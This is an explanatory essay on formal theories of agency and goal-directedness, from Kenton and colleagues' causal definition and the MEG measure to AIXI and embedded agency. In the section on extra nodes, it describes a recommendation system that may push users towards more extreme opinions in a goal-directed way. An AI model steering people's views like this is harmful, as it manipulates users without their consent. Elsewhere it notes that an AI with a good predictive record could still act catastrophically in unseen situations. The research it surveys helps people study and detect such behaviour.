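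The grid world also gives the two sides different information. The device senses one cell ahead, while the agent's planner has the whole map and the triangle's position on it. The researchers had also already decided which object was the system, what it could sense and what counted as one of its moves. That hardly matters for a triangle on a grid, but for a tree or a company these decisions would be a large part of the problem.

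### Who pays for the planner?

A deeper difficulty is that a planner is itself a program. If devices can be any program, one of them consists of a planner and a goal, and it does exactly what the agent does. Orseau and colleagues point out that the device description of an agent therefore never needs to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner. They avoided this problem in the grid world because their devices were simple tables of reactions, which cannot contain a planner, and the agent description did not count the planner's length.

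One remedy is to count running time as well as length, so that a device that plans is penalised for the time its calculations take. But Orseau and colleagues found that this can overcorrect. If agents' planning time is still not counted, almost anything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty in bits for a goal. This might work well in practice, but there is no independent reason to double the penalty rather than triple it.

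Leaving the planning method out of a description's length makes more sense when the observer already knows how to plan. People can already work out much of what someone with a given goal would do, so "it wants to win at Go" is a short and useful description for them. An observer without this ability would have to be told how to plan before the description meant anything.

### Rational, or perfectly irrational

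Suppose we have decided that something is an agent and want to know its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that we can't identify the goal by choosing the simplest explanation of the agent's behaviour, even if we know how the agent would act in every possible situation.

They describe an agent as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents the agent's goal. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

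For any planner p, there is an opposite planner −p, which reverses the sign of the reward it receives and then does what p would do. In symbols, −p(R) = p(−R). If we give the opposite planner the opposite reward, the two signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So if (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it equally well. The "wait and see" heater could be a competent device whose goal is a comfortable room, or a device whose goal is an uncomfortable room and which is as bad as possible at achieving it. The second description is longer by only a couple of minus signs.

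By the theorem, the description lengths of the two pairs differ by at most a small constant c in any "reasonable" programming language. A language is reasonable if a few basic operations, such as reversing both signs or applying a planner to a reward, never add more than c bits to a description. The choice of language has to be restricted because, as with universal intelligence, we could otherwise contrive one that favours either pair.

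Watching for longer doesn't help, since the two pairs give the same action in every situation. But the difference matters when building a machine to help people get what they want, because a machine that inferred (−p, −R) would work towards the opposite.

Nobody believes that people are perfectly irrational, and ruling this out takes only a few bits, but it requires an extra assumption that comes from neither the behaviour nor the preference for simplicity. The problem also arises in less absurd cases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. Most of us would call that a bias, but we could also describe it as an unusual taste for paying more after seeing a high number. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that separate biases from tastes "normative". They argue that people must share many of these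 assumptions, because we often agree about what other people want.

The proof also covers three planner-reward pairs that do not resemble a normal person. The first combines a planner that follows π whatever the reward with a reward of zero. The second combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward for following π. The third reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward in the second. Each is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits π, because a program can run the shortest pair to get π and then construct any of the three from it, which adds very little length in a reasonable language.

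The first of these pairs is really a device, since its goal has no effect. So if the planner's length is counted, an agent description can never be more than c bits shorter than a device description of the same behaviour. Orseau and colleagues found the same limit, but their planner's length was not counted, which could widen the gap. Measuring running time doesn't help much either, because a planner that just follows π takes no longer than π itself.

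The remaining part of the argument is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider correct is much more complex than these strange ones. They support this by pointing to the complexity of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality. The conjecture could be false, because the shortest way to generate complicated human behaviour might be to combine roughly the goals and biases that people really have. Even then, the pair with both signs reversed would be almost as short.

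Their best prospect for telling the pairs apart is to look inside the agent. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he has been betting confidently, and she calls. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but either would explain her call. Reading the procedure she uses to decide might show us whether it relies on the cards or on Bob's manner, but we would still have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob.

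### Does it matter that the verdict depends on the observer?

Orseau and colleagues describe their result as a subjective probability, which depends on what the observer knows and can calculate. Whether this is a defect depends on what the definition is for.

Dennett argues that two people can use different patterns to predict the same thing without either being wrong about what is there. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on how a series of dots will continue. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one, makes fewer errors and spends much longer on each calculation. Both can get rich. Each is free to choose a pattern, but whether it wins money depends on the dots. Dennett uses this test to distinguish the intentional stance from astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns. He says people have got rich by selling those patterns to others,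 but never by betting on them.

Abel and colleagues suggest that choosing the reference frame with the most predictive or explanatory power could become a general rule, which would at least make the choice less arbitrary. Under this rule, the stone is not an agent for anyone who knows Newton's laws, but a strong Go program is an agent for almost anybody who plays against it. An engineer with a copy of the program and a fast computer might find it easier to run the copy than to reason about its goals. On Dennett's account, though, the pattern that other people use is still real, even if the engineer doesn't need it.

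This approach has a problem when two good explanations disagree. In Dennett's later example, Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well for years, and each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat it as one of the errors he always expected to make, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation described her real beliefs.

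This is hard to accept as an account of what Ella wanted, and it is also a practical problem for AI safety. Two interpretations of an AI system could both have excellent records of predicting its behaviour and still differ on whether it would do something catastrophic in a situation that has never come up. A method that scores explanations by their average success gives little weight to one rare case, however serious the consequences. Dennett accepts that someone who looked more closely at the details beforehand might have seen what Ella was going to do, but that person would have given up the intentional stance and started to study how she works.

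## Agency as a response to changed consequences

Jones and Brown predicted Ella's behaviour equally well for years, and only a new situation could make their predictions differ. With a machine, an experimenter can often create such a situation on purpose. The heater with a jammed switch and the device designed to overheat the room behave identically as long as the heater heats. But if the heater had cooled the room, the switch would still have jammed in the "on" position, whereas the designer would have built a device that keeps the heater off.

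In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The idea comes from Dennett, who described agents as moved by reasons. A firm sets its price because of the profit it expects, so it would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared less about cost. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

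Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices uses only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues think it may therefore wrongly classify the rock as an agent, since the rock does the one thing that best stops the water. They add that the comparison can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours. A record of a single choice between left and right is already about as short as a description can be, so describing the choice in terms of a goal can't make it shorter.

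### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another when changing the first directly changes the second. Observation alone usually isn't enough to draw the arrows. The temperature of a room and the reading on its thermometer rise and fall together, so an observer can't tell from that pattern which causes the other. Finding out requires an intervention, which means setting one variable from outside and overriding its normal causes. Warming the thermometer by hand leaves the room cold, but heating the room with a fire raises the reading, so the arrow runs from the room to the thermometer.

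An arrow shows that one variable affects another, but not the rule behind the effect, such as "the heater warms the room by 1 degree a minute". Kenton and colleagues call this rule the variable's mechanism and give it a node of its own. Experimenters can then intervene by changing a variable's value once (e.g. forcing the room to 25 degrees) or by changing its mechanism (e.g. replacing the heater with a weaker one).

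The mechanism of a decision is the system's policy, so the definition of an agent requires an arrow from a mechanism in the environment to the policy. Researchers who use causal graphs often assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. For example, the way air gets colder with altitude does not depend on how many mountains a country has. A policy is an exception, because it changes when the consequences of acting change.

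### From a mouse's choices to its goal

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability 0.75 it ends up where it chose to go, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. An experimenter can change the ice, the location of the cheese, or both:

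| Change | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese is on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Mouse goes where it chose only 25% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Both | 70% | 30% | Right |

The mouse can adapt only if it has a way to learn about the change. So the experimenter changes the mechanism, puts the mouse in the grid repeatedly, and records its policy once its choices have settled. Strictly speaking, this would take infinitely many trials. Policies chosen after different interventions also contain information about the environment, and an algorithm in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses them to recover a causal model of it.

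The procedure for finding decisions and utilities has four steps:

1. Take each pair of nodes, including the mechanisms. Hold everything else fixed, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds. For the mouse, this gives arrows to its policy from the mechanism of the ice and from the mechanism of the cheese.
2. Separate ends from means. For each arrow from a variable's mechanism to a policy, stop the variable from affecting anything else and see if the policy still responds. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position was only a means. Nothing in the model depends on getting the cheese, so that arrow survives.
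3. Check that the policy responds because of its consequences. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, it should stop adjusting to the location of the cheese. If it goes on adjusting, something other than the consequences is driving the change.
4. Call an arrow "terminal" if it passes both tests. The variable at its start is a utility and the one at its end is a decision. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

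Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right decisions, utilities and agents, given five assumptions, one of which is that every agent responds optimally to every change in the mechanisms. The theorem therefore shows that experiments can find the agents in a system that already consists of ideal agents, but not that everything that adapts is an agent. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the real decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

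The procedure can also count agents wrongly. If a person and a robot share one utility function, it treats them as a single agent. It also misses an agent whose choices affect its own utility only through another agent's response to its policy.

The extra nodes are still useful in practice. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommendation system for *predicted* clicks, using a model of each user's original opinions. The system would then seem to have no incentive to push people towards more extreme views. Kenton and colleagues point out that the predictions usually come from data on how past users behaved. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, the data would change, and so would the predictions and the policy. By the same test as for the mouse, the system may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The ordinary graph doesn't show this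 possibility because it leaves out the mechanisms.

### The rewired thermostat

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. Someone then replaces the heater with an air conditioner on the same wire. Each device changes the temperature by 1 degree a minute while it is on, and the room keeps its temperature while the device is off.

| Room now | Thermostat's signal | A minute later with the heater | A minute later with the air conditioner |
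|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | On | 19 | 17 |
| 22 | Off | 22 | 22 |

A cold room therefore moves further from 20 degrees, as it did when someone swapped the thermostat's connections, and a room at 22 degrees stays too warm. The opposite rule, "on above 20", would now work well, but the thermostat keeps the old one. No arrow runs from the device's mechanism to the thermostat's policy, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition.

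The result changes if the system includes the people who designed the thermostat. If they had known that it would cool the room, they would probably have built it the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. A trained policy usually stays the same when its actions start to have different effects, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. So they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They consider this insight important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

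This definition handles some of the awkward cases well. A factory would make wider caps for wider bottles, so the system of factory and cap adapts, but the cap alone doesn't. Evolution would have produced a different liver if different substances had been poisonous, but presumably the same liver if healthy people had earned less than sick ones. The definition therefore connects the liver to breaking down toxins and not to Filan's bank balance, as he wanted.

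Orseau and colleagues considered a trained Go network a clear example of something that deserves the intentional stance, but it fails this test. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network alone would go on making the same moves. This will not reassure people who worry about powerful AI, since a fixed policy can still do a great deal of harm in the environment that shaped it.

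The meaning of adapting a policy can also be unclear. One example is the controller that tests its connections when it starts up and stores the result. After a rewiring and a restart, it sends a different signal at 18 degrees than it did before, without any help from its designers. If its policy is the rule that connects the current temperature to a signal, it has adapted and may be an agent. But if its policy is the rule that connects its whole history to a signal, the policy hasn't changed. Kenton and colleagues avoid this ambiguity for the mouse by letting it learn between trials but not during one. Someone applying the definition to the controller has to decide where one trial ends and the next begins.

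### How well a goal predicts

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who both worked on *Discovering Agents*, later helped develop a different approach. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that one can often draw the same causal model with or without separate mechanism nodes. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only if those nodes are included. It also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas Levine, for instance, describes agency as a matter of degree, from a thermostat to a chess engine that plans many moves ahead.

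They went back to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing if it helps to predict behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with random guesses. For a policy π and a candidate utility function U, it is

MEG(π, U) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(action) − log(1/n) ) ]

Reading the parts:

- π* is a model of how something pursuing U might behave. For every expected utility that some policy can achieve, the set of models includes the most random policy that achieves exactly that much. This covers competent agents and clumsy ones, and assumes nothing about them except how well they do.
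- π*(action) is the probability that the model gives to the action the system takes, based on what the system observes.
- n is the number of available actions, so log(1/n) is the score of a uniform policy, which chooses each action with equal probability. Subtracting it means that a goal gets credit only for predicting better than chance.
- The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when it follows π.

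Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The most random policies here choose each direction with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the utility of going that way and β represents competence. The policy with β = log 2 goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so it is the best model of the mouse. Using natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform policy scores log ½, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19.

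| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. The researchers say a policy that does worse than chance could get a negative score, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

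This matters for the rewired thermostat. If utility rises as the room gets closer to 20 degrees, the thermostat makes the better choice at both 18 and 22 degrees when it controls a heater, and the worse choice at both when it controls an air conditioner. MEG is therefore 0.69 in both cases. Including the sign would expose the problem, because the rewiring would change the score from 0.69 to −0.69. But someone would still have to do the rewiring, since MEG measures a policy in one environment at a time. The researchers call this the main drawback of their measure compared with the earlier definition, and suggest that calculating MEG after interventions might fix it.

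When the goal is unknown, one can calculate MEG for every utility function in a class and take the highest value. Or one can choose some target variables and allow every utility function that depends only on them. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates, in which getting it is better than, worse than, or as good as not getting it.

The target variables should normally exclude the system's own actions. Otherwise, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because a utility function can be tailored to it. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. Kosoy deals with tailor-made utility functions by penalising complicated goals, whereas MEG relies on someone choosing the right variables.

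The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach a goal in the top right. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else, and on 30% of moves the wind pushes it an extra square upward. In one experiment, they made a growing share of an otherwise optimal agent's moves random. They calculated MEG for the true reward and for the best utility function they found with a small neural network.

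| Share of random moves | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero, as they should. But at 10%, the function the network found scores more than ten times as high as the true reward. A likely reason is that the models in MEG make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. So the true reward predicts the agent's behaviour rather badly.

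Another experiment varied the size of the goal from one square to four and measured the MEG of optimal policies. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. An easier goal gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit, because more policies do well at it. MEG for the best utility function found stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The optimal agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does.

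With a single goal square, the network's function scored 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8. If the network could represent the true reward, a perfect search would have found a function that scored at least 37.8. The search guarantees only a lower bound, so a low score may mean that the search missed the goal.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin by changing the mouse's grid. If there is no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting it, so wandering about looks the same as searching. They conclude that, under MEG, any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it can't affect.

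MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is zero in this case. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this, but reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This is true only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed towards it at all, since a score of zero means that using the goal to predict behaviour works no better than guessing. The same result covers the example of a stone that supposedly wants cheese but can't move, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede.

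In their next example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the score depends on how one sets up the model. They are right, but this is a reason to state the candidate goal clearly, which MEG already requires. The score is zero if the target is where the mouse ends up, but it may be high if the target is the direction the mouse travels. These are different goals, and a mouse can pursue one without pursuing the other.

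Rajcic and Søgaard also worry that MEG doesn't separate having a goal from being able to achieve it, and naming a candidate goal doesn't help with this. A mouse that badly wants cheese but can't smell it behaves like a mouse with no interest in cheese, so both get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a possible remedy from Everitt and colleagues (2025), who test what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best that these abilities allow.

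They also ask how one could tell whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. MEG gives a partial answer. An experimenter can state each goal, find a situation in which the goals lead to different behaviour, and see which predicts the behaviour better. But she has to think of the goals first, and there will always be finer distinctions she hasn't tested. MacDermott and colleagues accept this limit. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show that a system has no goals.

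The central claim of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, is right if "objective" means independent of any choice of model. This is less damaging to MEG than it sounds, because MEG does not provide that kind of measurement. Its score depends on how the system behaves once the variables, the environment and the candidate goals are fixed. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if the measures' assumptions are made clear.

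Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system avoids the choice of model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that goals aren't directly encoded in a network's weights, since very different weights can serve the same goal. This conclusion seems too strong. Running a network on examples from both tasks would normally show which one it had learned, so the information is in the weights, even if those classifiers couldn't extract it. The tasks also only involved sorting points into two groups, which is very different from pursuing a goal.

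One example has two mice in the same grid. If they compete for the cheese, the best policy for each depends on the other's policy. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One can still calculate MEG for one mouse by fixing the other's policy and treating it as part of the environment, but this leaves out how a real rival would respond and the possibility that two cooperating mice are better described as one agent.

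### When a group is one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend the causal approach to groups. They define an agent relative to a utility function and a notion of rationality. Their main notion of rationality is best response, which means choosing a policy with the highest expected utility given everyone else's policies and the state of the world. A system is an agent in this sense if it would choose a best response to *every* possible change in the other mechanisms.

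If a utility function assigns the same value to every outcome, everything counts as an agent, as with the reward of zero. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in response to some change in the other mechanisms, a condition that excludes the rock in the pipe.

Treating a group as one agent involves comparing two models of the same system, a detailed one that contains every member and a coarse one that has a single decision for the whole group. One translation connects the values of their variables, and another connects their interventions. The coarse model is valid if intervening on the members and then summarising the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the coarse model. The group is a collective agent if its decision in a valid coarse model meets the definition of an agent.

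Their best example is actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design with two parts. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to make its ratings match the actual reward. The whole system intuitively aims to maximise the reward, although neither part does. Kenton and colleagues had applied their procedure to this system, found two agents, and suggested that a coarser model with one agent would also be accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser model is valid and that its single agent responds optimally with the reward as its utility.

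In the other direction, they also prove that if no member ever changes its policy in response to anything else, the group can't be a non-trivial agent either. This holds as long as the coarse model loses no information about whatever feeds into the group's decision, and every intervention on the coarse model corresponds to one on the members. They describe this result as a first example of a theorem that rules out collective agency.

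Most groups will fit a coarse model only approximately, so the researchers also tried a simulation. In it, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much their own country pollutes. Each citizen benefits from some pollution at home but suffers from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and calculated the new vote results. They then trained a neural network to translate these changes into preferences for whole countries, and tested whether five countries acting rationally on those preferences would pollute as much as the votes had decided. As a baseline, they used a forecast that ignored the changes.

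| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the cost their votes impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median of all votes | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

This fits the intuition that a country with a good way of combining its citizens' preferences acts more like a single agent than one that lets a random citizen decide. But it doesn't settle when a group is one agent, because there is no natural error threshold below which a country becomes an agent. The figures also depend on which changes the researchers made, how often they made them, and what form they chose for the countries' preferences. The failure in the last row shows that this network found no good translation, but another form of preferences might do better. Jørgensen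 and colleagues report that some groups count as collective agents under other notions of rationality but not under best response.

The framework makes the question more exact. Someone who claims that a company or a swarm of AI systems is a single agent has to state its utility function, its notion of rationality and the two translations. Others can then test the claim by intervening on the members. Two people who make these choices differently may both be right, since the actor-critic system can be two agents in one model and one agent in another.

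### What an experimenter needs to start with

All of these methods need someone to choose the variables, and different choices can identify different agents. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. If a model contains all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the readings, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility. They consider all three descriptions reasonable. Abel and colleagues use this dependence as part of their argument that agency is always relative to a reference frame.

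Kenton and colleagues require that an experimenter can measure and set each variable and its mechanism, and that no variable's value logically fixes another's. For example, a model can't have separate variables for the number of comfortable minutes and the number of uncomfortable minutes out of ten, because nobody could change one and hold the other fixed. Jørgensen and colleagues noticed that utilities can break this rule. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utilities can't vary independently. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore treat a utility as a function of the number of bicycles, not as a separate variable.

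Interventions are often harder to obtain than variables. MEG requires slightly less than the earlier procedure because it works without an explicit causal graph, but the experimenter must still be able to run different policies in the system's environment, so recordings of the system's behaviour are not enough. MEG's score also applies only to the situations that arise under the policy. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment.

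These methods are most promising for software in a simulation, where interventions are easy. They are much harder to use on systems whose goal-directedness comes from a long history. To test whether a tree together with its evolution is an agent, someone would have to change what sunlight does for plants and then wait many generations of trees.

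## Where an agent ends and its environment begins

To test whether a mouse in a grid is an agent, an experimenter first has to decide which part of the grid is the mouse. Most formal definitions leave this decision to whoever applies them. They start with a list of the actions that pass from the agent to the environment and the observations that pass back. Recent work that models both sides in detail, such as *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), still begins with an interface of this kind.

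The interface doesn't show which side is the agent, either. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) counts any policy as an agent, so swapping the lists of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. By this definition, a heated room is an agent that acts on its thermostat by sending it temperatures.

### AIXI plays from outside

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is the clearest example of an assumed boundary. At step k, it takes the action

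aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of ( [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q)) )

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Reading from the right:

- q is a program that might be generating the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what q outputs when it receives AIXI's actions, namely an observation o and a reward r for each one. Only programs that match everything AIXI has observed so far contribute.
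- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the final step m.
- The other sums cover all the ways the environment might respond, and each "max" assumes that AIXI will take the best action at that later step.

The environment program q receives AIXI's actions but can't change the fixed policy that produces them. If water drips onto the computer that runs AIXI, a program can describe the water, the computer and the loss of reward, but the formula still assumes that the next action will be the best one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

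Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to a video game player named Alexei. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller. The game is a function that turns a series of button presses into a series of pictures. Alexei can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, so it can damage her and she can alter herself. Two terms that are clear for Alexei lose their meaning for her.

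The first is "choose". Alexei chooses by comparing what the game would return for different button presses, which works because the function has a value even for presses he never makes. Emmy takes only one action, and that action is a fact about her world like any other. It is unclear what it means for this action to be better than the others, since the others never happen.

The second is "the environment as a function". A function takes an input from outside, but Emmy's world already contains her action. To treat the rest of the world as a function of what she does, she has to decide where she ends and the rest begins. If another robot has the same program and the same experiences, it will do whatever she does, and it isn't clear whether she is choosing for one robot or for two.

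Emmy's size is also a problem for Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. She can't store an accurate model of even one world as big as the one she lives in.

Ordinary software works well even though the boundary between agent and environment is unclear. A chess program is part of the physical world, but its designers can safely treat the game as a function from moves to positions because nothing on the board can alter the computer. Treating the agent as separate from its environment is riskier when the environment contains copies of the agent, accurate predictions of its behaviour, or ways to modify it.

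### The five and the ten

The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong when an agent reasons about itself as part of the world. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it calculates the expected value of each action from conditional probabilities, and already knows that it will take the ten. Then taking the five has probability zero, so calculating its expected value means dividing zero by zero.

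Logic can lead to a worse mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own source code and searches for proofs of statements like "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, this program always takes the five, for the following reason:

1. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".
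2. Suppose P has a proof. Then the agent will find it and take the five, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The second half is also true, because in logic an if-statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
4. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P itself. The agent finds this proof and takes the five.

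AIXI avoids the problem because each program q returns a reward for every action, including actions AIXI will never take.

### Putting AIXI into its environment

Another difficulty arises if the environment contains a second AIXI. AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can compute what AIXI does. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, the true environment is therefore not among those the first AIXI considers.

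Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Their "joint AIXI" uses the same programs to predict both its actions and its observations, so it treats both as products of the same laws. They try it on a simple environment where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same digit back.

They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct series of replies falls to zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI assigns stays above a fixed positive number. In joint AIXI, the agent's own actions affect each program's weight, so a program can gain weight by predicting the actions well even if it predicts the replies badly.

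Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to one lets joint AIXI eventually learn to predict any deterministic environment that a program can generate, whatever actions the agent takes. It is an open problem whether this extends to environments with randomness.

The negative result is also weaker than it looks. It assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and no program can generate the harmful sequences. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so we don't know whether it would behave well in practice. Joint AIXI also keeps part of the old boundary, since its history still alternates between symbols labelled actions and symbols labelled observations.

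Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It widens the set of environments to include programs that can consult a special "oracle", so the set contains agents like reflective AIXI itself. Its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Such a model also needs some way to identify which bits are the agent.

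### Finding entities without a given boundary

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts from the fact that the same laws of physics hold in regions with and without humans. Yet regions without humans or other agents are usually much less dangerous, so there must be some difference between them. He looks for this difference in multivariate Markov chains, which are systems of many variables whose next values depend, perhaps with some randomness, on their current ones. The Game of Life is an example, with each cell as a variable.

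In a system like the Game of Life, we can't define an entity as a fixed set of cells, because a glider moves across the board and might never appear in another run of the same game. Finding the important shapes at each moment and matching them up over time doesn't always work either. When two gliders collide and one comes out, it may be unclear which of the original two it is, if either.

Biehl therefore looks for patterns in space and time together. A pattern assigns particular values to particular cells at particular moments, and it is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To measure this, we divide the pattern x into parts and calculate

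log₂ ( p(x) / product of the probabilities of the parts )

The result is positive if the whole pattern is more probable than it would be if the parts were independent. Biehl defines the pattern's complete local integration as the lowest result over all possible divisions.

Suppose cells A and B are each alive half the time, and both are alive 40% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The pattern "A and B are both alive" can be divided in only one way, which scores log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.68 bits. Add a distant cell C, which is alive half the time regardless of the others. All three are alive 20% of the time.

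| How we divide the pattern | Product of the parts' probabilities | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all separate | 0.125 | 0.68 |
| A with C, B separate | 0.125 | 0.68 |
| B with C, A separate | 0.125 | 0.68 |
| A with B, C separate | 0.2 | 0 |

The lowest score is 0, so the three cells together are not an entity, while A and B together are. We can tell from the scores that C is outside, without having to specify this in advance.

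Biehl points out that soap bubbles also pass this test, and a bottle cap probably would too. He defines action and perception for entities, but not what it means for one to pursue a goal. The calculation is also impractical for large systems, because there are 115,974 ways to divide a pattern of ten cells and more than 50 trillion for twenty.

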